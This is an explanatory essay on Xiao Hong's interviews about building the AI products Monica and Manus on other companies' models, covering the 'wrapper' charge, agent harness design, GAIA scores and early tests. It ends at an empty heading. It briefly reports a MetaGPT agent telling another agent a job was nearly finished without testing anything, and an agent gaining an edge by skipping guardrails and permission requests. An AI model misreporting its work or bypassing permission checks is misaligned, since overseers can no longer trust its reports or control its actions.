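# Xiao Hong's interviews on building Monica and Manus, and the charge that they are "wrappers"

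## Xiao Hong, Butterfly Effect and the meaning of "wrapper"

Xiao Hong (肖弘) is a Chinese entrepreneur and the founder and chief executive of Butterfly Effect (蝴蝶效应). The company makes Monica, an AI assistant that works inside a web browser, and Manus, an AI product that carries out whole tasks, such as researching a question and delivering a finished file. Both products run on AI models from other companies, including Anthropic and Alibaba. In long interviews, especially a three-hour podcast with the journalist Zhang Xiaojun in March 2025, Xiao argued that a startup can build a lasting business this way. Critics call such products 套壳 (taoke), or "wrappers", meaning a thin outer layer over somebody else's work.

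### One request, from product to model and back

Claude, GPT and Qwen are foundation models, large general models on which many products can run. Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, which train them, are model companies. Butterfly Effect is an application company, which builds products on such models and does not train its own from scratch. An application company's software sends requests to a model company's model through an API, a paid interface.

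Suppose someone using Monica opens a long English article and asks for a summary in Thai. The browser extension combines the text of the page with the question and instructions that Monica's engineers wrote in advance. To choose a model, Monica uses a system Xiao's team built that picks a cheap and capable combination for each type of task, according to 虎嗅网's *Manus的生存悖论* (2026), an essay on the Chinese business site Huxiu whose title means "Manus's survival paradox". Monica sends the combined text through the API to the model company's computers, where the model produces a summary, and then displays the summary beside the article. The user deals only with Monica. The model company bills Butterfly Effect by the token, the small unit of text that models read and write, for both input and output.

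Manus is an agent, a system that plans and carries out a task in several steps using tools. If a user asks it to compare ten hotels and put the prices in a spreadsheet, the model first replies with an instruction, such as to open a certain web page. The software around the model, known as the harness, opens the page, adds what it finds to a running record and sends the whole record back to the model for the next decision. This repeats until the spreadsheet is done. Because every step sends all the earlier steps again, the model takes in far more text than it produces. Ji Yichao (季逸超), the company's chief scientist, put the average ratio at about 100 to 1 in engineering notes that 虎嗅网 cites. One request from a user thus turns into many paid requests to a supplier. Much of the dispute over wrappers is about how much the harness's work is worth.

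### From WeChat tools to Manus

Xiao had built on other companies' technology for years before he worked on AI. He studied at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan. In an interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Manus* (2025), an article from a newsletter on Chinese technology, he recalled that he performed poorly there and teamed up with more technical classmates to make tools for WeChat, Tencent's messaging app. An anonymous social network and a second-hand marketplace failed. In 2015 he founded Nightingale Technology (夜莺科技), which made Yiban (壹伴), a tool for laying out articles on WeChat's "official accounts", which businesses and writers use to publish to their followers.

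The team raised no more than 8 million yuan in total during the Yiban years, 虎嗅网 reports. Liu Yuan, a partner at ZhenFund, a venture firm that backed Xiao, recalled that almost every other venture firm in China had said no, and that he had set up more than 130 chat groups to introduce Xiao to investors. They kept asking what would keep competitors out, and objected that building on WeChat was like growing vegetables in a landlord's backyard, because Tencent owned the platform.

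Xiao's next product tested that objection. In December 2019 Tencent released a new version of WeCom, its WeChat for businesses, that connected to ordinary users' contacts, feeds and group chats. Many companies were then managing their customers with unofficial add-ons to personal WeChat accounts. Xiao expected a crackdown on them and built Weiban (微伴), a customer-management tool, on WeCom's official interface. At the end of May 2020, Tencent blocked WeTool, the largest of the add-ons. Xiao published an article at two in the morning telling WeTool's customers how to move to Weiban. By six it had more than 100,000 views, and from then on several hundred companies a day came to Weiban without any marketing.

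The investors were right about the risk of depending on Tencent's platform, since WeTool lost its business overnight. But they had not considered that a company built on the platform might guess what Tencent would shut down next. Tencent itself invested in Nightingale in 2021, alongside the software company Minglue (明略科技). Their three rounds came to several hundred million yuan. Xiao thought prices for business software had overheated, and sold the company to Minglue.

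Xiao left Minglue in 2022 to start Monica. 虎嗅网, drawing on an earlier Chinese account, dates the project to 20 November 2022 and cites this as another example of him being early, but that was only ten days before ChatGPT's release, which is weak evidence of foresight. In a January 2024 interview, Xiao recalled that he had still been cautious about AI that autumn, and the decision that shaped Monica came after ChatGPT's release. The founder of Jasper, an AI writing company, had talked of bringing AI to every text box on the internet, but Jasper prioritized business customers, and Xiao decided to target consumers.

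Published accounts disagree on whether Butterfly Effect dates from 2022 or 2024, and the name covers more than one legal entity. 凤凰网's *Manus母公司官宣完成超5亿美元融资，江西籍创始人重启国内布局* (2026), a report on the company's latest funding, states that it opened a Wuhan branch in 2022. A reader of ChinaTalk found a Singapore company, Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd., named in the terms of service on the company's website. 东方财富网's *Manus创始人在北京成立蝴蝶新生科技公司* (2026) reports that Xiao registered another company, wholly owned by him, in Beijing on 30 November 2026. The operating business dates from 2022. The 2024 date may refer to one of the other entities, or to the team behind Manus, which formed that year.

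Monica began as a browser plug-in that, like "ChatGPT for Google", showed AI answers alongside search results. In the first half of 2023 Xiao's team added all the major models because users wanted them, and Monica grew into a general assistant that could also summarise videos and web pages. Xiao aimed it at consumers outside China, a market he considered larger and easier to make money in. Within a year and a half, Monica's annualized revenue (current revenue scaled up to a full year) had passed $10 million.

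By 2024 Monica had competition from Doubao and Kimi, Chinese assistants whose makers train their own models and whose browser plug-ins had much the same functions. According to ChinaTalk, ByteDance, which owns Doubao, offered $30 million for Monica early that year and Xiao refused. 虎嗅网 cautions that reports of the offer conflict and that nobody has confirmed the sum.

Xiao had meanwhile concluded that a plug-in's growth was limited, and wanted to build a whole browser around AI. Ji Yichao, who had written a browser in high school and later built a search engine, joined in 2023, according to ChainCatcher's *Manus founder reveals financing information for the first time*. In an interview retold in AI Proem's *'Mens et Manus', the story of Manus. Its brains and hands*, Ji recalled that the team worked on the browser for about six months and gave it up, unable to say what it would give people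 that Monica did not.

They released Manus instead, on 5 March 2025 according to 虎嗅网 and 6 March according to ChinaTalk. Users could watch it operate a computer by itself, opening pages, writing code and handing over files at the end. Access was by invitation only, and within a week the waiting list had reached about two million people. Ji compares Monica to sashimi, which is only as good as the fish, and Manus to a cooked seafood dish, which also depends on the kitchen's skill. Ji thereby concedes a good deal to the critics about Monica and rests the company's defence on Manus.

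Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, as Caixin Global's *Meta Acquires Chinese-Founded AI Agent Startup Manus* (2025) reported, but on 27 April 2026 Chinese regulators prohibited the deal and ordered the parties to undo it. Manus announced its return to independence on 1 September, and on 8 October its parent announced more than $500 million in new funding, according to 凤凰网.

All four products follow the same pattern, which 虎嗅网 calls 依附式创新, or "dependent innovation". A large company builds a basic capability, and Xiao's team finds a gap between that capability and what ordinary people can do with it, then sells a product that fills it. According to the essay, how long such a product lasts depends on how close it is to the platform's main business. Tencent had little interest in page layout, and Yiban survived until Xiao sold the company. But WeTool interfered with accounts and marketing,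 which Tencent guarded closely.

The move from WeChat to AI models also meant paying the platform for usage. Tencent did not charge Yiban for each article its users formatted, but a model company charges for every token.

### What 套壳 means

The Chinese term for "wrapper", 套壳, combines 套, to slip something over, and 壳, a shell. Among English-speaking programmers, "wrapper" is a neutral term for code that encloses other code and passes requests to it, but in the Chinese AI debate 套壳 is usually an accusation.

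The suspicion behind the "wrapper" charge began within months of ChatGPT's release. Xiao says valuations fell in March 2023 as people realised that a single application on top of a large model might not hold up as a business. The fastest-growing AI product after ChatGPT that spring was Poe, an app that gave users access to several companies' chatbots. Xiao approvingly described it as "essentially a shell around a big model", and told investors that a really good shell would still be a big deal. He was still using the word in September 2026, when he wrote about Cue, a new personal assistant from the Manus team, and discussed how the "shell" on top ought to change if an agent had its own phone number, email address and means of payment, as 华尔街见闻's *Manus创始人肖弘：Manus早于Codex和Claude cowork出现* reports.

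Manus carried the argument abroad. ChinaTalk ran its article on the launch under the question "Did a wrapper just best OpenAI and Anthropic?"

By 2026 Chinese writers were also using 套壳 for other kinds of conduct. 虎嗅网's *中国模型，全球底座* (2026), an essay on the spread of Chinese models abroad, applies it to HUMAIN, a Saudi state-backed company that hid the origin of its M3 model by presenting it as "100% Saudi". Readers noticed that M3 was exactly the same size as a model from the Chinese company MiniMax, and the man who had announced M3 then acknowledged that HUMAIN had built on MiniMax's work. *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统* (杨, 2026) uses the term for resellers who charge for a premium model and secretly pass requests to a weaker one, and reports on a tool for detecting them. Critics of Manus do not allege that kind of fraud. Concealment fits Manus better, because at launch the company said only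 that it used several models, and a co-founder confirmed the use of Claude after users had gone looking.

Even when people use "wrapper" only for products like Manus, they combine four claims that can each be true or false independently. Critics who prove the easiest one are often credited with proving all four.

1. The company has no model of its own. Butterfly Effect does not train foundation models, so the intelligence in its products comes from elsewhere.

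2. The product is easy to copy. Any competent team can send requests to the same models, and when a model improves, every product built on it improves at the same moment.

3. Suppliers can cut the company off or compete with it. A model company sets the price and the terms of access and can sell an agent of its own; 钛媒体's *AI应用层的定价权，正在从开发者手里转向平台* argues that APIs have made AI products easier to build while leaving the power over prices with the model platforms. This is the backyard objection with a new landlord.

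4. The marketing overstates the technology. Butterfly Effect introduced Manus as the world's first general-purpose AI agent and cited scores above those of OpenAI's Deep Research on GAIA, a benchmark of practical questions for AI assistants. On this view it took credit for abilities that belonged to the models underneath.

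## What Xiao Hong argues in his interviews

Xiao talks to the press far more than some other Chinese AI founders. ChinaTalk contrasts him with Liang Wenfeng, the media-shy founder of the model company DeepSeek. His case for building on other companies' models comes mainly from two interviews and a later post:

- **January 2024:** an interview about Monica. ChinaTalk, which translated parts of it, gives neither the interviewer nor the length.
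- **March 2025:** the podcast with Zhang Xiaojun, which runs for three hours.
- **29 September 2026:** a long post by Xiao on Jike, a Chinese social network.

The podcast is probably the "Tencent interview" that English-language reports cite. Feng reports in the South China Morning Post article *Chinese AI agent Manus transcends chatbots, founder of start-up Butterfly Effect says* that Xiao spoke to Tencent's news portal in February 2025 and that the interview came out in the week of the Manus launch. If they are the same interview, Xiao made these arguments before the public had seen Manus, so he was not replying to the criticism that followed.

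ChinaTalk also translated passages from the podcast, but several of the podcast's main arguments come from a second-hand source, *Xiao Hong (Red)* (立委, 2025), an English summary on Tencent Cloud's developer site. Li Wei, as the pen name reads, admired Xiao and would have invested in him "without hesitation". Some of the livelier phrasing in the summary is probably Li's own.

### Why Xiao did not train a model

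In the 2024 interview Xiao gave two reasons for not training a large model. He would not consider it "without sufficient business scale". He also expected large models in China to become part of cloud computing, with the cloud companies adapting and running them for each customer, so his own company would not need to.

In his earlier answer, Xiao left open the possibility of training a model once the company was big enough, but by the podcast he sounded firmer. Feng reports that he had not considered developing large language models "from day one", because he wanted to work on applications, which were still an immature part of the industry. The company may not have been able to afford to train a model anyway. Fortune (2025) cited Chinese reports that Butterfly Effect had raised more than $10 million, and noted that building a cutting-edge system from scratch can cost tens of millions.

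The plan works only if several companies keep selling good models at prices an application company can afford. The Chinese market was moving that way. Feng describes a price war among model companies and, after DeepSeek's low-cost success, a rush to release open-source models, which anyone can modify and run. Robin Li, the chief executive of Baidu, had complained in 2024 that the more than 100 Chinese models of the previous year wasted computing power, but this oversupply benefited companies that buy models.

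But Manus launched on Claude and modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen, and ChinaTalk points out that running it on Claude would make operating in China illegal. Xiao's forecast about Chinese cloud companies does not cover the terms an American supplier will set for a Chinese-founded customer.

### Poe, Monica and the value of a good shell

In 2024, Xiao answered the wrapper charge by pointing to Poe, which lets users choose among AI models. Poe's growth in March and April 2023 convinced him that users wanted this kind of wrapper and that a company could do well by perfecting it. Once Monica offered a similar choice of models, his team looked for further uses "step by step".

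Poe had one advantage that a model company would struggle to match, because OpenAI and Anthropic have little reason to offer each other's models in their own apps. Someone who wants both GPT and Claude in one place has to go to a third party. But two months of fast growth do not show that users will stay or that the business will make money. Xiao's team also showed how easy a shell is to copy when it saw Poe succeed and added the same feature to Monica within months.

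The harshest description of Monica is that it merely relayed questions to models and charged for the answers. Its defenders reply that a browser extension has to run on pages that other people designed, find the article among the menus and advertisements, and keep working when a site changes its layout. The choice of model and the ready-made instructions also meant that a user who clicked "summarise" did not have to know how to word the request.

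That is enough to refute the "merely relayed" charge, but it does not make Monica hard to copy, as the plug-ins from Doubao and Kimi showed. Choosing among models is also worth paying for only while the models differ noticeably in price or quality.

*Lessons from Xiao Hong of Manus AI*, a compilation from secondary sources, reports that Xiao answered questions about "repackaging" more briefly, saying that what matters is whether the product solves a real problem for its users. This is a reasonable test of usefulness, but investors were asking whether the product would last, and a useful product can still lose to a cheaper copy.

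The wrapper charge continued after Monica. *The Cognitive Edge Behind Manus and Cursor*, an essay from April 2026, describes the usual reaction on the Chinese internet to Meta's $2 billion offer for Manus and Elon Musk's $60 billion option to buy Cursor, an AI coding tool. It says commenters called both products wrappers and both buyers impulsive. The essay disputes this and argues that both companies made technical bets that paid off.

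### From Jasper to agents

In the podcast, as 立委 summarises it, Xiao divided the short history of AI applications into five stages, each named after a product or a type of product:

1. Jasper, the AI writing tool, gave users a form to fill in with an audience and a theme.
2. ChatGPT let them ask in ordinary language.
3. Monica could see the page they were reading and offer to summarise it.
4. Cursor wrote the code as well as talking about it.
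5. Agents take a whole task, plan it, work through it while the user does something else, and report back.

At each stage the user has to explain less and the software does more. Xiao told Tencent, according to Feng, that an agent is "more like a human being" than a chatbot because it acts on its surroundings and uses the feedback as its next prompt. In a passage ChinaTalk translated, he also suggests that white-collar life, a century of sitting at desks, "may be a detour for mankind", and he hopes AI could end it.

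Xiao concluded that each advance in models needs a new kind of product, which gives newcomers a chance. This assumes that someone other than the model company will make the new product, and his own examples only partly support that. Jasper, which defined the first stage, was an application company. ChatGPT, the second stage, came from Jasper's supplier, OpenAI, and did for free much of what Jasper charged for.

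### The new Andy and Bill's law

The original "Andy and Bill's law" is a joke about personal computers. Andy Grove's Intel kept making faster chips, Bill Gates's Microsoft kept using up the extra speed with heavier software, and people who bought new machines noticed little difference. In 立委's account, Xiao turned the joke into a strategy in which model companies keep producing more capable models and application companies use up the new capability by turning it into something users can notice.

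Suppose a new model makes fewer mistakes over a chain of twenty decisions. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe will see no improvement, but an agent filling in a spreadsheet of hotel prices may now finish it instead of stopping at the sixth hotel. Xiao's law holds to the extent that people need a product such as an agent to benefit from a better model.

The comparison with Microsoft is weaker. OpenAI and Anthropic sell their own assistants and agents to the public, whereas Intel did not sell a rival to Windows. Microsoft also kept its customers because their programs ran only on Windows, but Manus delivers ordinary files that a user can take to another agent. A PC buyer paid for the chip once, while Butterfly Effect pays its suppliers each time Manus works through a task, and its bill grows as Manus uses their models more.

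### Building before the model is ready

Based on the law, Xiao advised founders, half in jest according to 立委, to predict what models will be able to do next, build the application for it now, and wait. When the model arrives, their product is ready and competitors are only starting. Xiao had reportedly used this approach in his first startup, and the move to WeCom before Tencent blocked WeTool fits it.

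The founder has to predict both the new ability and its timing correctly. Xiao's team was sometimes wrong, as with the browser it abandoned. The model company also has to sell the new ability to outsiders soon. Even then, the model company can better predict what is coming, because it knows what it is training.

Anthropic put together Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, in ten days from existing internal components, according to Latent Space's *Felix 谈 Anthropic Claude Cowork 诞生、本地优先代理与知识工作的未来* (2026), Chinese notes on a podcast with Felix Rieseberg of Anthropic. People had already begun using Claude Code, the company's programming agent, for tasks other than programming. According to the notes, as general models improve, they may absorb many specialised wrapper products.

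Ten days gives an application company very little protection, but Cowork came out in January 2026, ten months after Manus. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent sooner, in July 2025. Data Phoenix published an onstage conversation with Zhang Tao, Manus's co-founder and product chief, held the day after that release, just after the audience had watched a comparison of the two products. A ChinaTalk podcast on the Manus launch had already discussed the fear that the big labs would crush such products, and the reply that the labs were neglecting them. The release dates support that reply for a few months in OpenAI's case and for most of a year in Anthropic's. Xiao's method can give the company a head start, but it needs something else to keep its users once its supplier releases a competing product.

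*AI shouldn't just think, it should also do*, a page on Manus's website, unintentionally makes the problem look worse. It describes how Manus reproduced in one hour a product that had taken the team more than a month to build. The company presents this as proof of what Manus can do. But if that result is typical, software that took a month to write no longer protects any company for long, including the one that makes Manus.

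### Why a newcomer might still win

立委 reports that Xiao expected ByteDance and other large companies to catch up quickly in agents, but still thought there would be room for a team like his.

He based this on a distinction between two ways of predicting. The first, which he called logical reasoning, extends the present in a straight line. Someone reasoning this way would expect Baidu to win at recommending content because it has the best algorithm engineers, but ByteDance won. They would also conclude that every opportunity belongs to a giant. The second treats the market as a game, in which each player's best move depends on what the others do and a new player can change everyone's plans. *Lessons from Xiao Hong of Manus AI* includes a line, which it traces to the podcast platform Xiaoyuzhou, advising people to make themselves an important variable in the game because the world does not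 extend in a straight line. Xiao added that a team that finds itself in the lead should become much more aggressive.

DeepSeek is a good example of what he meant. Its cheap model pushed rivals to release open models of their own, which gave application companies more suppliers to choose from. Few people extrapolating from 2023 would have predicted this.

Xiao's examples show that a newcomer can win, but not how often, because people rarely talk about the startups that entered the game and changed nothing. The examples also fit his own company badly, since ByteDance and DeepSeek each owned the technology that upset the market. ByteDance built its own recommendation system, and DeepSeek trained its own model. Treating competition as a game also means considering how opponents will respond, and when an agent becomes popular, the obvious response for a company that owns a model is to build its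 own agent.

Xiao told Zhang that people should not set application companies and model companies against each other, and he spoke of model companies with respect. This view makes commercial sense. Butterfly Effect pays for every token Manus uses, so its suppliers grow as it grows, and a supplier that drives away its best customers loses revenue. The two sides' interests conflict when the supplier can earn more by serving the end user directly. A model company can see which customers' usage is growing, which gives it a good idea of what to build next. Li concluded that the vision of model companies crushing everything, which Li attributes to OpenAI's Sam Altman, is at most half true.

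### Overseas markets and user data

Xiao also argues that the overseas market he chose for Monica might give Butterfly Effect something other companies lack. ChinaTalk found Monica's website in languages from Ukrainian and Persian to Thai and Hindi.

In the podcast he recommended the same choice to Chinese founders generally. He said every country would like to close itself off while the others stay open, so each hopes its own entrepreneurs will think globally. None of his company's founders had lived abroad for long, and he joked that their English had peaked in high school. But he argued that the world market was so much bigger that it would cover the "tuition fees" while they learned.

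He knew that politics could disrupt this, and said of geopolitics that "you can only treat it as an input". That is sensible for a founder who has already chosen a market, but less convincing as a reason for choosing one, because a company that sells abroad, runs on American models and keeps engineers in China has exposed itself to more governments than it needed to. Chinese regulators acted against the company in April 2026. 华侨网's *Manus重新布局中国市场，创始人发文* (2026) reports that by that September it was recruiting a team for a domestic product and working with Chinese model makers.

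Xiao's second argument concerns data. He called the information that Monica's plug-in collected "critical", and expected private data and context to "help differentiate us from the competition". An assistant with access to what someone has been reading and writing can give better answers, and the user loses that benefit by switching to another. ChinaTalk reads this as an attempt to build the kind of advantage that TikTok has.

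Xiao conceded that the data might not guarantee success. It would help most if rivals could not get it, but any company with a popular assistant or browser extension can collect much the same data, and the largest model companies have far more users. The data argument also conflicts with the overseas one. ChinaTalk reports that Monica's free Chrome extension asks for permission to log keystrokes. Gathering more such data from foreigners gives foreign governments and employers more reason to block a company with Chinese founders.

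### The September 2026 post

Xiao returned to these themes on Jike on 29 September 2026, the day after the company released Manus 2.0 and its personal assistant, Cue. He wrote that when Manus was made, there were no products like Claude Cowork or Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other computer work.

This is correct for those two products. OpenAI released the Codex agent in May 2025, two months after Manus, and Cowork came later still. *Manus这次，直接冲着“人”去了* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜, makes the narrower claim that neither yet existed in its current form.

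The claim would be wrong if it meant that Manus was the first agent. Anthropic released Computer Use, which let Claude operate a computer, in October 2024. OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a web browser, in January 2025, and Deep Research, which searched the web and wrote reports, in February. Claude Code, the product closest to Codex, appeared in preview in late February, a week or two before Manus. When Manus launched, Fortune noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and others already had agents that could browse, research and complete multi-step tasks.

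Sacra's *Manus at $90M/year*, a research firm's analysis, credits Manus with a different first: combining browser use, deep research and 29 outside tools and integrations in a single agent for consumers. Early users quoted by Fortune thought it rivalled anything on the market, and ChinaTalk relays reports that it did better than Computer Use and Operator on simple jobs such as rebooking a flight. The model companies had developed the individual abilities, and Manus was early in combining them in a form ordinary people wanted, which is roughly what Xiao had meant by a good shell.

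The post also compares Manus to a business that sells computers. Xiao wrote, as quoted by 华尔街见闻, that people may buy a computer mainly for work, but one that could not play videos or games would be a bit boring. He was defending the decision to make Manus a general agent, and the new version came with workspaces for editing video and making games. In the podcast, he had compared application companies to Microsoft, which made a fortune from the PC. The post does not mention that the firms that sold the computers, which used Intel's chips and Microsoft's software, mostly earned much thinner margins than either supplier.

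Xiao's remarks on the "shell" concern Cue. He wrote that a thing with its own phone number, email address, means of payment, computer and enough "intelligence" might perhaps be called a "person", and that the new shell might include group chats for many people and bots. In Cue, several agents can already share a chat with human users, and the user sets a spending limit for each agent's wallet.

In 2023, the shell Xiao described was a convenient way to reach a model. In this description, the model's intelligence is one of five items, and the application company adds the other four. These let an agent do things that a model alone cannot, such as phone a restaurant and pay the bill. But mailboxes, phone lines and payment accounts are ordinary services that a model company can also arrange, and Meta had released its own personal agent, Muse, earlier the same month.

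## Inside Manus: the "less structure, more intelligence" design and its tests

On 10 March 2025, within a week of the launch, Ji Yichao wrote on X that Manus ran on Anthropic's Claude and on versions of Alibaba's Qwen that had been fine-tuned, or trained further for a particular job. His post settled the easiest part of the wrapper charge, since it meant that Butterfly Effect had no foundation model of its own, but it left open how much the company had added. Rai, Zhu and Chan (2025), in *China's Manus follows DeepSeek in challenging U.S. AI lead*, called this unclear and pointed out that Manus, unlike DeepSeek, had come out with no detailed technical paper and no code or model weights for outsiders to examine.

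The fine-tuned Qwen models were the only part of Manus that the company had trained, and it may not have used them for long. In July 2025, Zhang Tao said in the onstage conversation that Data Phoenix published that Manus was using only Anthropic's and Google's models. The transcript is machine-made and may contain errors. If it is right, Manus had dropped Qwen and added Google in about four months, and by July the company's own contribution was almost entirely the harness.

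### The hand and the brain

"Less structure, more intelligence" appeared at the bottom of Manus's homepage. Zhang claimed credit for putting it there and, when asked what made Manus the best agent, chose it over everything else. "Structure" means the developers' instructions on how to do a task. Zhang's two examples were predefined workflows and different sets of standing instructions that limit what a model may do. The team wanted Manus to work without these and to serve as a "hand" for very smart models rather than as another brain.

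This is an unusual reply to the wrapper charge. The company concedes that the model belongs to someone else and boasts of how little it constrains that model, so its case rests on the harness.

### Fixed workflows and agents that plan

A week after the launch, Li Bojie, the chief scientist of Pine AI, another agent startup, used two programming terms to explain the alternative in GeekPark's live broadcast *AI Agent, Destined to Explode?!* (2025). Li called agents built on platforms such as Dify and Coze "compiled", because a developer fixes the steps beforehand, and Manus "interpreted", because it works out the steps as it goes.

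A compiled assistant for answering questions from a company's internal documents puts every question through the same steps. A model turns the question into keywords, ordinary software searches the documents, and a model writes an answer from the results. An interpreted agent starts with only the question and has to find the documents itself, but it can change the keywords or try Google if the first search fails. During one of Li Bojie's tests, the virtual machine that Manus was working on broke down. Where a fixed workflow would have reported an error and stopped, Manus asked Li Bojie to open the page and paste in the contents, then carried on.

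The flexible design is slower, more expensive and less predictable than a fixed workflow, which calls a model only where it needs one and behaves in much the same way each time. A fixed workflow can also include knowledge of a particular business, such as what an online shop sells and how its staff talk to customers. Manus had to plan from scratch and might spend ten minutes on a small job. Li Bojie expected both designs to survive, just as people still use calculators even though they have computers.

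Xiao's example was a question about how many animals appear at a given moment in a YouTube video. A developer could build a fixed workflow that fetches a video's transcript, finds the relevant passage and has a model answer from it. This would work for most lectures but fail here, because nobody in the video is likely to say how many animals are on screen. The developer could add a branch that reads the time from the question, captures that frame and sends it to a model that understands images. The workflow would then probably answer such questions faster and more cheaply than Manus, but it still couldn't tell which animal left the picture first, because that takes more than one frame.

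Manus had no such branch. Xiao recalls that it opened the video and skipped forward on its own to the right moment, where it could look at the picture and count. Each click and look at the screen required another paid request to the model, and the model could have skipped to the wrong place without detecting the error. This is one anecdote from the founder, but it shows the division of labour Zhang had in mind, in which Manus provided a video player and the model used what it had already learned to operate it.

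### Sutton's "Bitter Lesson"

Li Bojie connected the slogan with "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the AI researcher Rich Sutton. Sutton argued that researchers had repeatedly built their own knowledge into AI programs, which helped in the short run, but that general methods using more computing power eventually did better. Li Bojie gave the example of Xiaoice, a Microsoft chatbot whose developers added a new skill each week, such as writing couplets or solving riddles. It seemed able to do everything, but it couldn't handle the kind of long question people now ask ChatGPT.

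Ji's earlier company trained its own models for extracting information and searching by meaning, and GPT-3 made them irrelevant "overnight". In *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, Ji (2025) says this experience led Manus to build on existing models instead of training its own. Each round of changes had taken weeks of training, while the team could improve a harness in hours. Ji wanted Manus to be a boat that rises with the tide of model progress, not a pillar stuck in the seabed.

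Sutton's essay is an awkward fit for an application company. It is about methods that learn and search, and at Manus the model suppliers do most of the learning. A harness consists largely of human knowledge about how to get good work out of a model. If Sutton is right, better models should make much of the harness unnecessary.

Li Bojie also noticed that Manus had more structure than its slogan suggested. According to Li, it used different agents for operating the computer, writing code and searching, an engineering technique for getting round the limits of a single agent. *From Mind to Machine* (2025), a paper on Manus, instead describes one agent that plans, another that executes, and a third that verifies the results and can send the work back for a new plan. Under either description, the developers had decided part of how the work should proceed.

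Such divisions can go wrong. Li Bojie had tried MetaGPT, a system in which agents play the roles in a software team, and found that the "programmer" told the "product manager" a job was almost finished although it had tested nothing.

### How much engineering "less structure" takes

Ji published the company's engineering notes in July 2025, after the team had rebuilt its agent framework four times. An average task took around 50 tool calls, and most of Ji's advice is about managing the growing record of earlier steps, which engineers call the context.

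Much of it concerns money. If a task has 50 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens to the record, the model reads 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second and 50,000 at the last, or 1,275,000 altogether. At the price Ji quotes for Claude Sonnet, $3 per million input tokens, that costs about $3.80. All but 50,000 of those tokens are repeats. If the model company has cached its earlier work on them, it charges $0.30 per million for the repeats, and the cost of reading falls to about 52 cents.

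The cache works only for text that matches from the beginning, up to the first changed token. A developer who puts the time, to the second, at the top of the instructions therefore loses nearly all the saving, as does one whose software writes out old records with the fields in a different order. Ji considered the share of input that comes from the cache the most important single measure for an agent in commercial use.

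The other techniques deal with ways in which models go wrong over long tasks:

- **Too many tools.** A model with hundreds of tools picks the wrong one more often. Ji's team tried loading tools only when needed, but changing the list spoiled the cache and confused the model when the record mentioned a tool that had disappeared. Manus instead keeps the full list and blocks some tools at the moment of choice. All the browser tools have names starting with "browser_", so the harness can easily restrict the model to those.
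- **Too much to read.** Manus stores long material in files. It can drop the text of a web page from the record if it keeps the address, because the model can open the page again.
- **Forgotten goals.** Manus writes a to-do list and keeps rewriting it. This puts the plan at the end of the record, where the model pays more attention to it.
- **Repeated mistakes.** The harness leaves failed actions and error messages in view. Ji found that a model which can see that something failed is less likely to try it again.
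- **Falling into a rhythm.** When Manus reviews 20 résumés, the model may start treating each one like the last. The harness varies the wording and format of the record slightly to break the pattern.

An agent can be "simple" and still take four rebuilds, because nearly all this work concerns what the model sees and what it costs. The model still decides how to compare the hotels or count the animals. The slogan is somewhat exaggerated, though, since the harness prescribes part of the procedure when it forbids certain tools at certain moments or makes the model reply to a new user message before taking any action.

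Ji published many of Manus's engineering methods, and Zhang said the company had never regarded technical secrets as its protection against copying. It relied on working fast, and hoped always to be three months ahead. *What Did Peak Ji Talk About Before Manus Was Acquired by Meta?* (2026), a listener's notes on a long interview from December 2025, reports that Ji described building agents as "doing 1000 small things right, not 3 big things". A competitor who reads about five or six of those things still has most of the work to do. The published methods also date quickly. *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (2025), a December blog post that shares its title with Ji's own, reports that Ji had already described a harness that had changed since the July version.

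### The GAIA scores

At the launch, the company's main evidence was the GAIA benchmark, on which it reported higher scores than OpenAI's Deep Research at every level. The article *manus leading the charge in autonomous ai*, on a United Nations University site, repeats the figures. The level descriptions below are from Li Bojie.

| GAIA level | What the questions need | Manus | Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|
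| 1 | At most one tool, under five steps | 86.5% | 74.3% |
| 2 | Several tools, five to ten steps | 70.1% | 69.1% |
| 3 | Several tools and expert-level analysis | 57.7% | 47.6% |

Manus's lead is about 12 points on the easiest questions and 10 on the hardest, but only one point in the middle, which is too little to mean much. These are the company's own figures. GAIA is also a public benchmark, so a team can adjust its agent to that type of question before announcing a score.

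Li Bojie found Manus's lead plausible because it could search, look at pages and write code, while OpenAI's Operator, for example, mostly clicked around a screen like an ordinary user. But when Li had Manus and OpenAI's Deep Research write reports in five fields, Deep Research went deeper in most cases. OpenAI had trained its model specifically for research, and it seemed to draw on better sources.

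One question was which technology leader would be happiest if Nvidia could no longer sell its graphics chips to China. Manus's answer assumed that Nvidia's rival AMD would gain. Deep Research's answer took into account that the same restrictions would probably hit AMD's chips too. Li Bojie works for another agent company, and five fields is a small sample. But GAIA covers many kinds of task, so a high score on it does not make a product the best at writing reports.

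The scores are out of date. 虎嗅网 notes that Writer, an American AI company, later overtook Manus on GAIA, and Manus has since changed its models and harness.

### What early testers found

The first users disagreed about Manus. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, told Rai and colleagues that it produced "great quality outcomes", though more slowly than Deep Research. Yiran Chen, an engineering professor at Duke University, called it "a half-finished product". Other users complained of crashes and factual mistakes.

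heise's *The Chinese AI agent Manus brings web search, Ubuntu sandbox*, a hands-on report from the German technology publisher, shows how much the results could vary. When heise repeated a programming request word for word, Manus wrote much more complicated code the second time, and it would not compile. Later attempts went better, but heise had already noticed the usage limit after a few tries.

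Manus looked strongest in comparisons with Operator. The policy researcher Dean Ball said on a ChinaTalk podcast recorded after the launch that Operator consistently failed to book a train ticket on Amtrak's website, while Manus succeeded on its first attempt. Shawn Wang of Latent Space reported that Manus also "consistently came out on top" in side-by-side tests by members of that community, but he didn't say how many tests they had run. He was suspicious, though, of a launch that gave invitation codes to influencers.

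Ball thought Manus beat Operator partly because it had no guardrails. OpenAI has a reputation to protect, and people inside the company would object to releasing an unrestricted agent. An agent that asks for permission less often, or refuses less, will finish more bookings. Part of Manus's lead may therefore have come from accepting risks that OpenAI would not, and a larger company could choose to accept them too. Ball did not plan to use Manus daily, partly for security reasons.

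Critics such as the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz called Manus a Claude wrapper, and they were largely right about where its intelligence came from. But Anthropic had its own agent for operating a computer, so access to Claude does not by itself explain why Manus impressed users so much. Ball said on the podcast that Manus was just "good product execution", not a shocking technical innovation.

### OpenManus and the missing comparison

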